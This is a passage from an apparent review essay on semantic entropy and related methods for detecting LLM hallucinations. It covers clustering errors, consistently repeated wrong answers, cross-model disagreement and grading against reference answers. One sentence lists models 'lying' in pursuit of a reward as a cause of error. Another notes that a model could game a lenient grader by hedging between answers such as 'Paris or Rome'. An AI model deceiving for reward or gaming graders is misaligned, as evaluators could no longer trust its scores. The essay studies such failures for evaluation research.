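No matching test shows how the NLI model scores contradictory pairs. It may well score them far below 0.29. If so, its ranking of pairs would be better than its yes-or-no classifications, which would help explain why the same NLI model harms methods that use graded scores, such as kernel language entropy, less than methods that use hard clusters.

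### Chains and the order of comparison

Sameness of meaning should be symmetric and transitive. Symmetry is easy to guarantee. The strict rule checks entailment in both directions, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on which answer comes first. Prompting a model only once to judge whether two answers match doesn't guarantee symmetry, because swapping the answers might change the reply.

Transitivity is a harder problem. Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which five mean A, four mean C, and one is vague. The judge correctly finds that A and C don't match, but it matches the vague answer with both. Since the greedy algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of each cluster, the result depends on which answer comes first.

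| First answer | Cluster sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| An A answer | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| A C answer | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| The vague answer | 10 | 0 |

All three rows use the same answers and verdicts. If the order is random, the vague answer comes first one time in ten, and the model then appears completely certain.

Similarity scores don't avoid this. Two answers can each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a third and still have a similarity as low as −0.28 with each other. With a cut-off of 0.5, the third answer links two that don't match each other. The operator that Hoche and colleagues trained is symmetric by design, but its matches aren't guaranteed to be transitive.

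Kuhn and colleagues didn't count how often the order of comparison changed their clusters. Checking this would take little compute. A researcher could store the verdicts for all 45 pairs, shuffle the answers many times, and measure how much the entropy changes.

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proposes using the judge's verdicts on all pairs of answers at once. The method assumes that the judge links two answers with probability $p$ if they mean the same thing and with a different probability $q$ if they don't. It then groups the answers by spectral clustering, which computes eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian of the whole network of links and groups answers with similar entries in those eigenvectors. The user must supply the number of groups or estimate it separately. Liu proves that, under this model of the judge's errors,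 the estimated entropy converges, as the number of texts grows, to the value that perfect clusters would give.

This removes the dependence on order, and it deals well with random mistakes, since one wrong verdict carries little weight among many right ones. But the mistakes in the diagnostic tests don't look random. If an NLI model consistently fails to match short answers with long ones, six answers with the same meaning might form two tight groups, one of three short answers and one of three long ones. Spectral clustering would reliably find both groups, giving an entropy of 1.09 instead of 0.67, and collecting more answers wouldn't fix this.

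The guarantee is also weak at the sample sizes people use. For two equally common meanings and ten texts, the error bound is about 0.54 even with the most favourable constants, while the entropy can't exceed 0.69.

### False splits in small samples

Ten answers may be too few to reveal every meaning a model would produce. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that discrete semantic entropy is too low on average for this reason. Assuming a simple distribution in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, they expect ten answers to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four.

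False splits push the other way, so the two errors can partly hide each other. Correcting only one of them can then make the score worse. One of the corrections that McCabe and colleagues consider comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If $n$ answers form $k$ clusters and $f_1$ of these contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

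$$\widehat{|S|} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

Now suppose all ten answers mean the same thing, but the judge wrongly puts three of them in clusters of their own. There are then four clusters, three of which hold one answer, and the formula gives 40/7, or about 5.7 meanings, instead of one. The formula counts each false split as evidence of meanings not yet found, so it enlarges the judge's error.

McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with the spectral one by Lin and colleagues and used the result to adjust the entropy. Their adjusted score was closer to the target than the ordinary discrete score in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. With a Mistral model on biomedical questions, for instance, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

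The target in this comparison was the semantic entropy of 100 answers, since nobody knows the true value. But the same kind of NLI judge grouped those 100 answers. If it falsely splits long answers from short ones, the target contains that error too, and an estimator scores better for reproducing it. The experiment is good evidence that the correction makes up for a small sample, but it can't show that the corrected entropy is closer to the model's real variation in meaning. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they took the clusters as given and that missed matches could bias the entropy upwards.

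### What a different judge changes

If grouping errors matter, a better judge should improve the final score. The operator that Hoche and colleagues trained improved it on average, but the results varied widely. The next table shows semantic entropy with the NLI model and then with the new operator, for the three text-only models.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
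| HotpotQA | 0.684 → 0.726 | 0.653 → 0.726 | 0.686 → 0.722 |
| TriviaQA | 0.672 → 0.848 | 0.458 → 0.843 | 0.602 → 0.831 |
| WebQuestions | 0.557 → 0.736 | 0.436 → 0.733 | 0.470 → 0.689 |

Three of the starting values are below 0.5, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude it. In those cases, semantic entropy tended to give right answers higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. False splits are the likely cause, because the prompts did not limit length and a model that knew the answer could express it in anything from one word to a paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for a single brief sentence. An AUROC obtained with brief answers may therefore be a poor guide to how the same judge performs when answer length is not limited.

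The count of 126 comparisons, 120 of which showed a gain, appears to include 18 for token entropy, a score that uses the model's uncertainty about each word and doesn't group answers. At least three of the six comparisons without a gain were for token entropy, so the methods that do compare answers showed a gain in at least 105 of 108.

A further experiment suggests why training helped. The untrained sentence encoder had an average AUROC of 0.679 in a spectral method. Training it only to bring matching answers together lowered this to 0.650. Training it also to push apart answers to different questions gave 0.705, and pushing apart right and wrong answers to the same question gave 0.759. So this encoder's main problem was apparently false merges, and it improved most when trained to distinguish answers that share a topic but state different facts.

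But part of the gain may come from false splits rather than more accurate grouping. The operator's training data contained no matching pairs of wrong answers, so it may have learned to group right answers well but to separate wrong ones even when they agree. Entropy would then be lower when the model is right and higher when it is wrong, which would improve AUROC.

Hoche and colleagues address this worry with a single example. Their operator gives "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France" a similarity of 0.980, about the same as for the corresponding sentences about Paris. These sentences share nearly all their words, so the example is weak evidence. They also checked which word in an answer carries the most weight in the operator's representation. In 72% of 232 answers, that word was part of the correct answer itself, compared with 4% for a word picked at random.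 This is fairly convincing evidence that the operator has learned to find the relevant fact, but again they looked only at correct answers. A test on wrong answers that agree but are worded differently would be more informative.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, improved the grouping without training a new operator. They first group identical answers, then merge pairs whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.92, and then use an NLI model on the remaining pairs. A final step reconsiders borderline cases. Replacing the usual grouping with this one raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all six settings they tried, by 0.016 to 0.173.

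The biggest gains came when the evaluated model could read the passage containing the answer. On the SQuAD dataset, AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.730 for a Llama model and from 0.533 to 0.706 for a Qwen model. Without the passage, the gains on the same questions were about 0.03. A plausible reason is that a model given the passage varies its wording much more than its meaning, so false splits make up most of the entropy.

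The diagnostic tests raise some doubt about this procedure. A similarity of 0.92 is barely above the average of 0.91 that Hoche and colleagues found for sentences that contradict each other. The two studies may have used different encoders, and shorter answers may be easier to tell apart. Still, a rule that merges answers on similarity before checking for contradiction could reduce false splits but add false merges. A higher AUROC shows that the rule improved error detection on these datasets overall, but it doesn't measure how many false merges the rule made.

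### Grouping compared with hand labels

The direct way to check whether a judge groups answers correctly is to have people group the same answers, but few researchers have done this.

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each of their two datasets by hand. Their NLI model matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (the appendix gives 95.3%). These are good results for a small model, but overall accuracy doesn't separate false merges from false splits. It also depends on how many of the pairs have the same meaning. If nine in ten do, a judge that always answers "same" is 90% accurate and never detects uncertainty. The answers in these datasets did tend to form few clusters.

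The judge's accuracy also fell sharply when the model's answers varied most. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, which nobody would choose in practice, many answers became meaningless combinations of words from the passage. They labelled 100 of the judge's verdicts at this setting and found that only 61% were right. At such temperatures, semantic entropy did worse than an entropy over wordings.

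Farquhar and colleagues relied on human ratings that supported GPT-3.5 as the judge. OpenAI has since retired that model, so no one can still run the judge that was compared with human raters, and McCabe and colleagues had to use GPT-4o-mini when they reproduced the method.

McCabe and colleagues also made POTATO, the most detailed hand-labelled set. It has 131 questions with more than one acceptable answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then had several judges group the same answers, including GPT-4o-mini itself and a small NLI model that received the answers without the question.

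They used three measures of agreement. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs on which judge and annotator agree. The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* uses only pairs that at least one of them put together. It is the geometric mean of the share of the judge's matches that the annotator also made and the share of the annotator's matches that the judge also made. *Normalised mutual information* measures, from 0 to 1, how much information one grouping gives about the other. For the ten answers at the start of this section, the two basic mistakes score as follows.

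| Mistake | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| False merge (6, 4 becomes 10) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0 |
| False split (6, 4 becomes 3, 3, 4) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The NLI model matched or beat GPT-4o-mini on pairwise agreement and the Fowlkes–Mallows index but did worse on mutual information. McCabe and colleagues judged the two roughly equal and used the NLI model in the rest of their work because it was cheaper.

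They report separate results for questions whose answers all share one meaning and for questions whose answers have several. This matters for mutual information, because when there is only one meaning, separating a single answer out of 100 lowers the score from 1 to 0. A judge that occasionally separates answers that mean the same thing can therefore do very badly on this measure while agreeing with the annotator on nearly every pair. The published columns may also contain a mistake. For one embedding-based method, mutual information in the single-meaning column falls as the method merges more freely, when it should rise. The overall comparison seems more reliable than the breakdown by number of meanings.

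POTATO is especially relevant because GPT-4o-mini grouped its own answers. If the same confusions had affected both its answers and its grouping, an outside judge should have had an advantage, but the small NLI model had no clear one. This is only weak evidence that self-grouping is harmless, because GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than the NLI model and might have been expected to group the answers much better. The task may have been too easy for ability to matter, or judging its own answers may have made GPT-4o-mini's grouping worse and cancelled out its advantage. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a model of similar ability from another developer to group the same answers.

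Having only one annotator is also a limitation. "Moonlight Sonata" and "Piano Sonata No. 14" are the same piece, but an annotator who doesn't know this would put them in different groups, and a judge that correctly grouped them together would then be scored as wrong. Without a second annotator, it is impossible to estimate how many such mistakes the labels contain or how often people would disagree.

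The answers in POTATO are also mostly names, so a judge has little chance to make the worst mistakes seen in the diagnostic tests, which occurred when one answer was much longer than the other or added correct details. Specialised material may be harder still. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (2025), the grouping succeeded for only 30% of the questions, although the scores still gave some indication of which answers were unreliable.

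## Answers that are wrong the same way every time

Better grouping can't fix every failure of semantic entropy. Suppose a model has learned that Madrid is the capital of France and gives that answer all ten times it is asked. A perfect judge puts the ten answers in one cluster, so the discrete entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. Ten answers of "Paris" would also be grouped correctly and score 0, so the score doesn't distinguish the wrong answer from the right one.

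A *stable error* is a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning every time. Like a false merge, it gives wrong answers a low entropy. A better judge would correct a false merge by separating answers that differ in meaning, but it can't raise the entropy of a stable error this way. It can even remove a useful warning, because a weaker judge may wrongly separate the repeated answers and so give them a high entropy.

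| Ten answers | Judge | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five "Madrid", five "Toulouse" | Merges them | 0 |
| Five "Madrid", five "Toulouse" | Perfect | 0.69 |
| Five "Madrid", five "The capital of France is Madrid" | Splits short from long | 0.69 |
| Five "Madrid", five "The capital of France is Madrid" | Perfect | 0 |

In the third row, the false split happens to flag a wrong answer, and correcting the split removes the flag. The operator that Hoche and colleagues trained improves error detection on average, but it still groups identical wrong answers together. They describe this grouping as exactly what the uncertainty scores require. That's true if the scores are meant to measure variation in meaning, but the grouping doesn't help detect errors that are the same every time.

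### The errors that semantic entropy targets

In their 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues separate confabulations, the arbitrary errors that semantic entropy is meant to catch, from errors with three other causes: false training data such as common misconceptions, "lying" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They wrote that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". In a blog post published with the paper, they complained that "hallucination" had come to cover almost every kind of error, although there was no reason to expect all these errors to share a single mechanism.

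Their tests nevertheless counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers that are stable, and $A_{\text{stable}}$ and $A_{\text{unstable}}$ are the AUROCs for each kind of error against the same right answers, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{stable}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{unstable}}$$

A stable error has an entropy of 0, so it can tie with a right answer but never score higher. A tie counts as half a win, so $A_{\text{stable}}$ can't exceed 0.5, and it is 0.45 if 90% of right answers also have an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore called their results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The reasoning is sound, but the lower, overall figure describes how well the method works for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right.

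They also argued that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on the model's internal states, even though the classifier can detect other kinds of error too. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier may have been poor.

Papers disagree on what "confabulation" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it as an error that persists under every rewording of the question and every plausible setting, and defines a *semantic illusion* as an error that disappears under at least one rewording. This is nearly the reverse of the *Nature* paper's usage, although a model that gave a different wrong date every time would be confabulating under both definitions. The distinction is useful because an answer can stay the same when researchers repeat one prompt but change when they reword it, so some stable errors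 may be easier to expose than ten identical answers suggest.

### The case against consistency as a safeguard

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that this limitation undermines most of the field. Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The mainstream methods are forms of clustering. Semantic entropy forms clusters explicitly, graph methods do so implicitly through the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, and asking a model whether its answer is true tests whether the answer falls in a high-confidence region of the model's internal states.
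2. Clustering measures how data points relate to each other. A tight, well-separated cluster needn't correspond to anything true.
3. Models often repeat the same wrong answer with high confidence.
4. These methods therefore can't separate justified certainty from confident error, and they give users a false sense of safety where the risk is greatest.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for semantic entropy and the graph methods. The claim about asking the model is much weaker. Chen and colleagues support it with a plot of one model's internal states on one dataset, in which the answers rated likely to be true sit close together. But any property a model represents internally, including actual correctness, might produce such a plot. A model can also repeat a wrong answer and still rate it as doubtful when asked, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

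They add that the scores depend heavily on settings such as temperature and the number of samples, and that different methods flag different questions. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions, they listed the 10% of questions that each method scored as most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and a spectral method shared about 24% of their questions, a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all items on either list) of 0.134. Semantic entropy and the self-rating shared about 15%, while two random lists would share 10%. Agreement this low is somewhat at odds with the paper's claim that all these methods are "philosophically identical".

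Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that an uncertainty score should measure what a model believes, so that high confidence in a learned falsehood is a correct reading. They accept that belief and correctness differ, but reply that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge these scores by AUROC against correctness. This seems right to me as a criticism of how researchers advertise the scores, though it isn't an objection to measuring belief for its own sake.

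Another position paper, published by Joseph Hoche, Maxime Corlay and others in May 2026, makes the same distinction in its title, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. Hoche and colleagues cite it in their paper on the trained operator as a warning against confusing disagreement with reliability. The operator paper is compatible with that warning, because a more accurate measure of disagreement can still be a poor measure of reliability.

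### When a partial detector is useful

The obvious reply is that if arbitrary errors are common, catching them is valuable even if stable errors get through. Chen and colleagues respond that a high average AUROC mostly reflects easy cases, and that removing the obvious failures isn't enough in medicine or law.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the mix of stable and unstable errors. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 questions. In both columns, the score flags 80% of unstable errors, no stable errors and 10% of right answers.

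| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 900 |
| Unstable errors | 200 | 20 |
| Stable errors | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Error rate before flagging | 30% | 10% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 18.2% | 9.4% |

The detector is equally sensitive for both models, but the filter removes more than half of the weaker model's errors and barely changes the stronger model's error rate. Most of its flags are correct for the weaker model, while 90 of its 106 flags for the stronger model are false alarms.

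Chen and colleagues propose a stricter test that measures the share of errors caught when fewer than 0.1% of right answers are falsely flagged. This would expose the problem, since no cut-off can catch an error with an entropy of 0 without also flagging every right answer with an entropy of 0. But it would need a large test set, because with 1,000 right answers, even one false alarm would reach the limit.

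### How common stable errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the most direct count of errors that a model repeats. For each question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if an NLI model judged all 15 and the original answer to be equivalent. They tested five Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions.

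As the models grew, unstable errors fell sharply while the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly. The share of errors that are stable therefore increased. Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on the two kinds separately, using four models. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable ones. (The figures slightly above 0.5 imply that the entropy wasn't exactly 0 for every stable error, perhaps because the scores came from different samples.)

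For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, the two figures were 0.88 and 0.46. By the formula above, the overall AUROC would be about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were stable and 0.63 if three-fifths were. A score could therefore get steadily worse at predicting errors as models improve, even if the method stayed the same.

The count depends on the judge. One false split among 16 answers causes a stable error to be counted as unstable, so the true number of stable errors may be higher. The trend is also uncertain, because larger models may vary their wording less and so give the NLI model fewer chances to split matching answers. All nine models date from 2024, so applying the trend to the much stronger models of late 2026 is an extrapolation. I still think the trend's direction is the more likely one, since more training should remove guesses more readily than falsehoods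 that the training data repeats.

Other researchers have measured high certainty rather than strict repetition. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) covers errors on questions whose answers the models knew. Between 10% and 40% of those errors exceeded the chosen certainty threshold, with semantic entropy as one of the measures of certainty. *HACK* (2025), with a very similar set-up, found 9% to 43% across models, prompts and measures. These ranges aren't shares of all errors, because they leave out questions that the models couldn't answer. But since the models knew the right answers, a gap or falsehood in their training data can't be the whole reason for these confident mistakes.

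Common misconceptions are a harder test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, with five answers per question. The average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. For scale, if one of the five answers differs in meaning from the rest and all count equally, the entropy is 0.50. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the models' internal states.

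Models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, as *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out. Sampling then misses this uncertainty. Adding token probabilities recovers some information, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines them with semantic entropy, still found consistently confident errors difficult to identify.

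Other signals detect these errors better than semantic entropy does. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on stable errors, which is evidence against treating that method as just another form of clustering. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states reached 0.69 to 0.86. Stable errors can therefore be partly detected using the model itself, though the classifiers need labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

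### Comparing answers across models

If one model always answers "Madrid", a different model may well answer "Paris". Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that needs only the text of the answers. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the evaluated model's answers, $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$ the answers of comparison model $i$ out of $m$, and $s$ the similarity of two answers. Then

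$$\mathrm{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad \mathrm{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s\big(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\big)$$

$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{TU} - \mathrm{AU}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is how much the evaluated model's answers differ from one another. Total uncertainty (TU) is how much they differ from the other models' answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is TU minus AU, the disagreement between models that the evaluated model's own variation doesn't account for. The next table assumes four comparison models and a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 for all others.

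| Evaluated model | Comparison models | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Madrid | Three always Paris, one always Madrid | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always Madrid | All always Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Paris | All always Madrid | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris six times in ten, Madrid four | All always Paris | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

Semantic entropy misses the case in the first row. In the last row, the evaluated model's answers already differ in meaning from one another, and EU adds nothing.

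Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and on ten tasks including question answering, translation, summarisation and mathematics. They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one, so that the number of samples was equal. TU consistently beat AU in AUROC and in deciding which questions to leave unanswered. When they divided the answers into thirds by AU, EU separated right answers from wrong ones best in the lowest third, and less well as AU rose. Even among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had significantly higher EU than right ones.

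Consulting a second model only when the first is moderately unsure, as one earlier method did, saves money but misses the errors that the first model repeats every time. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. This makes sense because two good summaries can differ without either being wrong.

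*CoE* (2026) proposes another score for the same situation, in which several models each have low entropy but give answers with different meanings. Tan and colleagues use a second model differently, feeding it the first model's answer, training a classifier on its internal states, and combining the result with a classifier trained on the first model. For stable errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 0.869, so using a larger second model helped more than using one from a different family.

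All of these methods depend on the models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of the stable errors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though this is probably partly because the Llama model is larger. When models share an error, comparing their answers fails in the same way as sampling one model repeatedly. In the second row of the table, five models agree on Madrid, and every measure of uncertainty is 0. The third row shows the opposite problem, where the only model that answers correctly gets the highest possible score.

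Hamidieh and colleagues say that the comparison models should cover a range of plausible answers, differ by more than small perturbations of one model, and be weighted in proportion to their credibility. In practice, they suggest using models of similar size from different developers, which were probably trained on overlapping data. Similar training makes the models comparable in ability, but it can also teach them the same popular falsehoods.

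## Grading an answer against a reference answer

Ten samples of "Madrid" and ten samples of "Paris" have the same semantic entropy, so sampling one model can't show which answer is right. If the dataset's makers recorded "Paris" as the reference answer, a grader can tell which is right just by checking which one matches it.

A grader takes a question $q$, a reference answer $r$ and a candidate answer $c$, and returns a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave these to GPT-4 and asked whether the candidate answer meant the same as the reference answer in the context of the question. Their grouping procedure had tested entailment in each direction separately, but their grading prompt used a single question about sameness, which leaves it to the grader how to treat an answer that is more or less specific than the reference.

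Longer answers need more than a yes-or-no grade. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers about company finances, GPT-4o grades a model's answer using the question, the financial reports and the reference answer. It gives 1 to 5 points each for accuracy, the numbers, and whether the evidence supports the answer, for a total of 3 to 15. Its evidence scores correlated least with those of human experts, which is unsurprising because that criterion depends least on comparing two answers.

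### Matching compared with multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind of grading with the alternatives. They began with hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because the rule-based program MATH-Verify can check the answers without a language model. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer the problems, then compared each grading method's verdicts with MATH-Verify's. The measure of agreement is again Scott's pi.

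| Way of grading | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging correctness without a reference | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model matching to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching to the reference | 0.98 |

Multiple choice does badly mainly because it gives too much credit. In 85% of its grading errors, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer on its own. The options themselves contain clues to the answer. When the researchers trained a small model to choose among the ten options in MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge, without seeing the question, it was right 41% of the time.

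A plausible total can be misleading, as in the third row. Judging options one at a time put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, because the method's mistakes in the two directions happened to cancel. With totals like these, a pi of 0.43 means the method disagreed with the program on roughly 28% of the answers.

Mathematics is a convenient case because a program could have graded the answers anyway. To test grading in ordinary language, the researchers hand-graded 800 answers from four leading models by different developers, on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). They report results for the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single right answer. The larger models that compared answers with a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as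 two human graders agreed with each other, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters came close. Models that judged without the reference did much worse, and in more than 80% of its errors, the strongest of them accepted a wrong answer.

Few people can check a graduate-level science answer from their own knowledge, so the human graders also compared each answer with the reference. The study therefore shows only that models can make this comparison as well as people can. If a reference was wrong, the human and the model using it probably made the same mistake and were counted as agreeing, while a judge working without the reference could be right and still be counted as disagreeing with the human.

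The grading method also affects how models rank. Among 17 models, several open ones, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1, fell noticeably in the MMLU-Pro rankings when they had to write their own answers, while some of OpenAI's smaller models rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20%, and the best model reached only 60%. The rankings stayed very stable when the researchers swapped one matching model for another, so the changes came from removing the multiple-choice options, not from the choice of matching model.

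Grading free-form answers against a reference costs about as much as a multiple-choice evaluation, because the saving from shorter responses roughly offsets the expense of matching. Models write longer responses to multiple-choice questions because they often solve the problem first, then work through the options when their answer isn't among them.

### From "is this true?" to "is this the same?"

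Let $A_q$ be the set of all correct answers to question $q$. Evaluating an answer $c$ means deciding whether $c$ belongs to $A_q$, which takes knowledge of the subject. A grader with a reference answer $r$ instead judges whether $c$ means the same as $r$. The two judgments agree if $r$ is correct and every other correct answer means the same as $r$, provided the grader relies on $r$ and not on its own idea of the right answer.

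When all this holds, a grader's inability to answer a question should not affect its grading. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. They collected 1,200 answers by six models to questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and had three analysts label each answer. Five of the six models then graded the answers with no reference, with a reference they had generated, or with one written or corrected by a person. Because the graders had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each grader got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the model grades and the human labels for four of the five graders.

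| Grader | Its own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

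Without a reference, these graders were much worse on questions that they couldn't answer. The fifth, Yi 1.5 34B, was about equally poor on questions it could and couldn't answer. The difficulty of the questions can't account for the low values in the third column, because the human reference brings kappa back up on the same questions. Difficulty could otherwise have been the explanation, since kappa also depends on how many answers are right, and hard questions have fewer right answers.

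Overall figures hide how much worse a model grades questions it cannot answer. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.48 across all questions, because it could answer most of them. The weakness appears on a benchmark's hardest questions, where a new model is also most likely to give correct answers that its grader could not. With a human reference, even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.63 overall, higher than GPT-4o's 0.52 with a reference it wrote itself.

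Whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a human wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its human-checked answers worked about as well as human references (kappa of 0.61 against 0.69, not a statistically significant difference). *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had earlier found that models that answered a question wrongly could still accurately grade answers to it, including their own, when they had the reference.

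This is the main reason grading against a reference is less circular than it looks. The remaining problems come from references that are too vague, too few or wrong, and from graders that don't follow them.

### References that leave something open

The launch date of BSkyB's digital service, which caused problems for grouping answers earlier, also causes problems for grading. The dataset's reference gives only the year, 1998, and the model answered "1 October 1998". The table shows the results of applying two simple rules to that answer and to one with an invented date.

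| Answer | True? | Accept only if answer and reference entail each other | Accept if the answer entails the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | yes | accept | accept |
| 1 October 1998 | yes | reject | accept |
| 3 March 1998 | no | reject | accept |

Neither rule gets all three right, and no rule based on the reference alone could, because the reference doesn't show whether October or March is correct. A grader can tell only if it knows the date. So when an answer goes beyond the reference, grading again depends on the grader's own knowledge, and the grader may share a false belief with the evaluated model. This is more likely with a long answer that adds many details than with a bare name.

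Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. Someone who asked only for the year may not mind a wrong month, but a benchmark meant to count false statements would have missed one.

Answers that are less specific than the reference cause the opposite error. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict partly because it tended to reject answers that were factually consistent with the reference but left out some detail. Small differences in wording can also lead graders to reject an answer. Those in *Reference-Guided Verdict* failed one over a single "a" in Neil Armstrong's sentence about one small step, which is defensible only if the question asks for his exact words rather than what he meant.

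A question can also have several correct answers, of which the reference gives only one. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, so their matching results don't cover this case. The removal cut their datasets by more than half and shifted them towards science and mathematics. Many of the removed questions had relied on their multiple-choice options to show what kind of answer was wanted. Chandak and colleagues suggest listing several references or writing questions that have only one short answer, as OpenAI tried to do for its benchmarks SimpleQA and BrowseComp.

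Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, grade answers against a list of references. One of their examples gives a passage on the history of Silesia and asks which state other than Bohemia ruled it. The passage supports three answers: Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire. A small Qwen model compares each answer given with each reference to produce two scores. *Recall* is the share of references that the answers cover, and *precision* is the share of answers that match a reference. A model that replies "Greater Moravia" and "Prussia" gets a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1/2.

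Measuring precision discourages a model from listing every answer it can think of. Ordinary graders need a similar safeguard, because a model could answer "Paris or Rome" and get credit if the grader notices the match and ignores the other city. Chandak and colleagues suggest also publishing multiple-choice scores, so that a model that scores well only when a grader matches its answers to references would look suspicious.

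For some tasks, no list of acceptable answers would be long enough. Two good translations or summaries may share few words and differ in emphasis, so Chandak and colleagues recommend grading them with a scoring guide. For programs, they recommend running the code. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, has a reference response for its questions, but its grader checks facts against the market evidence available at the time in question. This avoids penalising a sound analysis for differing from the reference, but it makes grading harder because the grader must work out whether the evidence supports the answer.

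### References that are wrong

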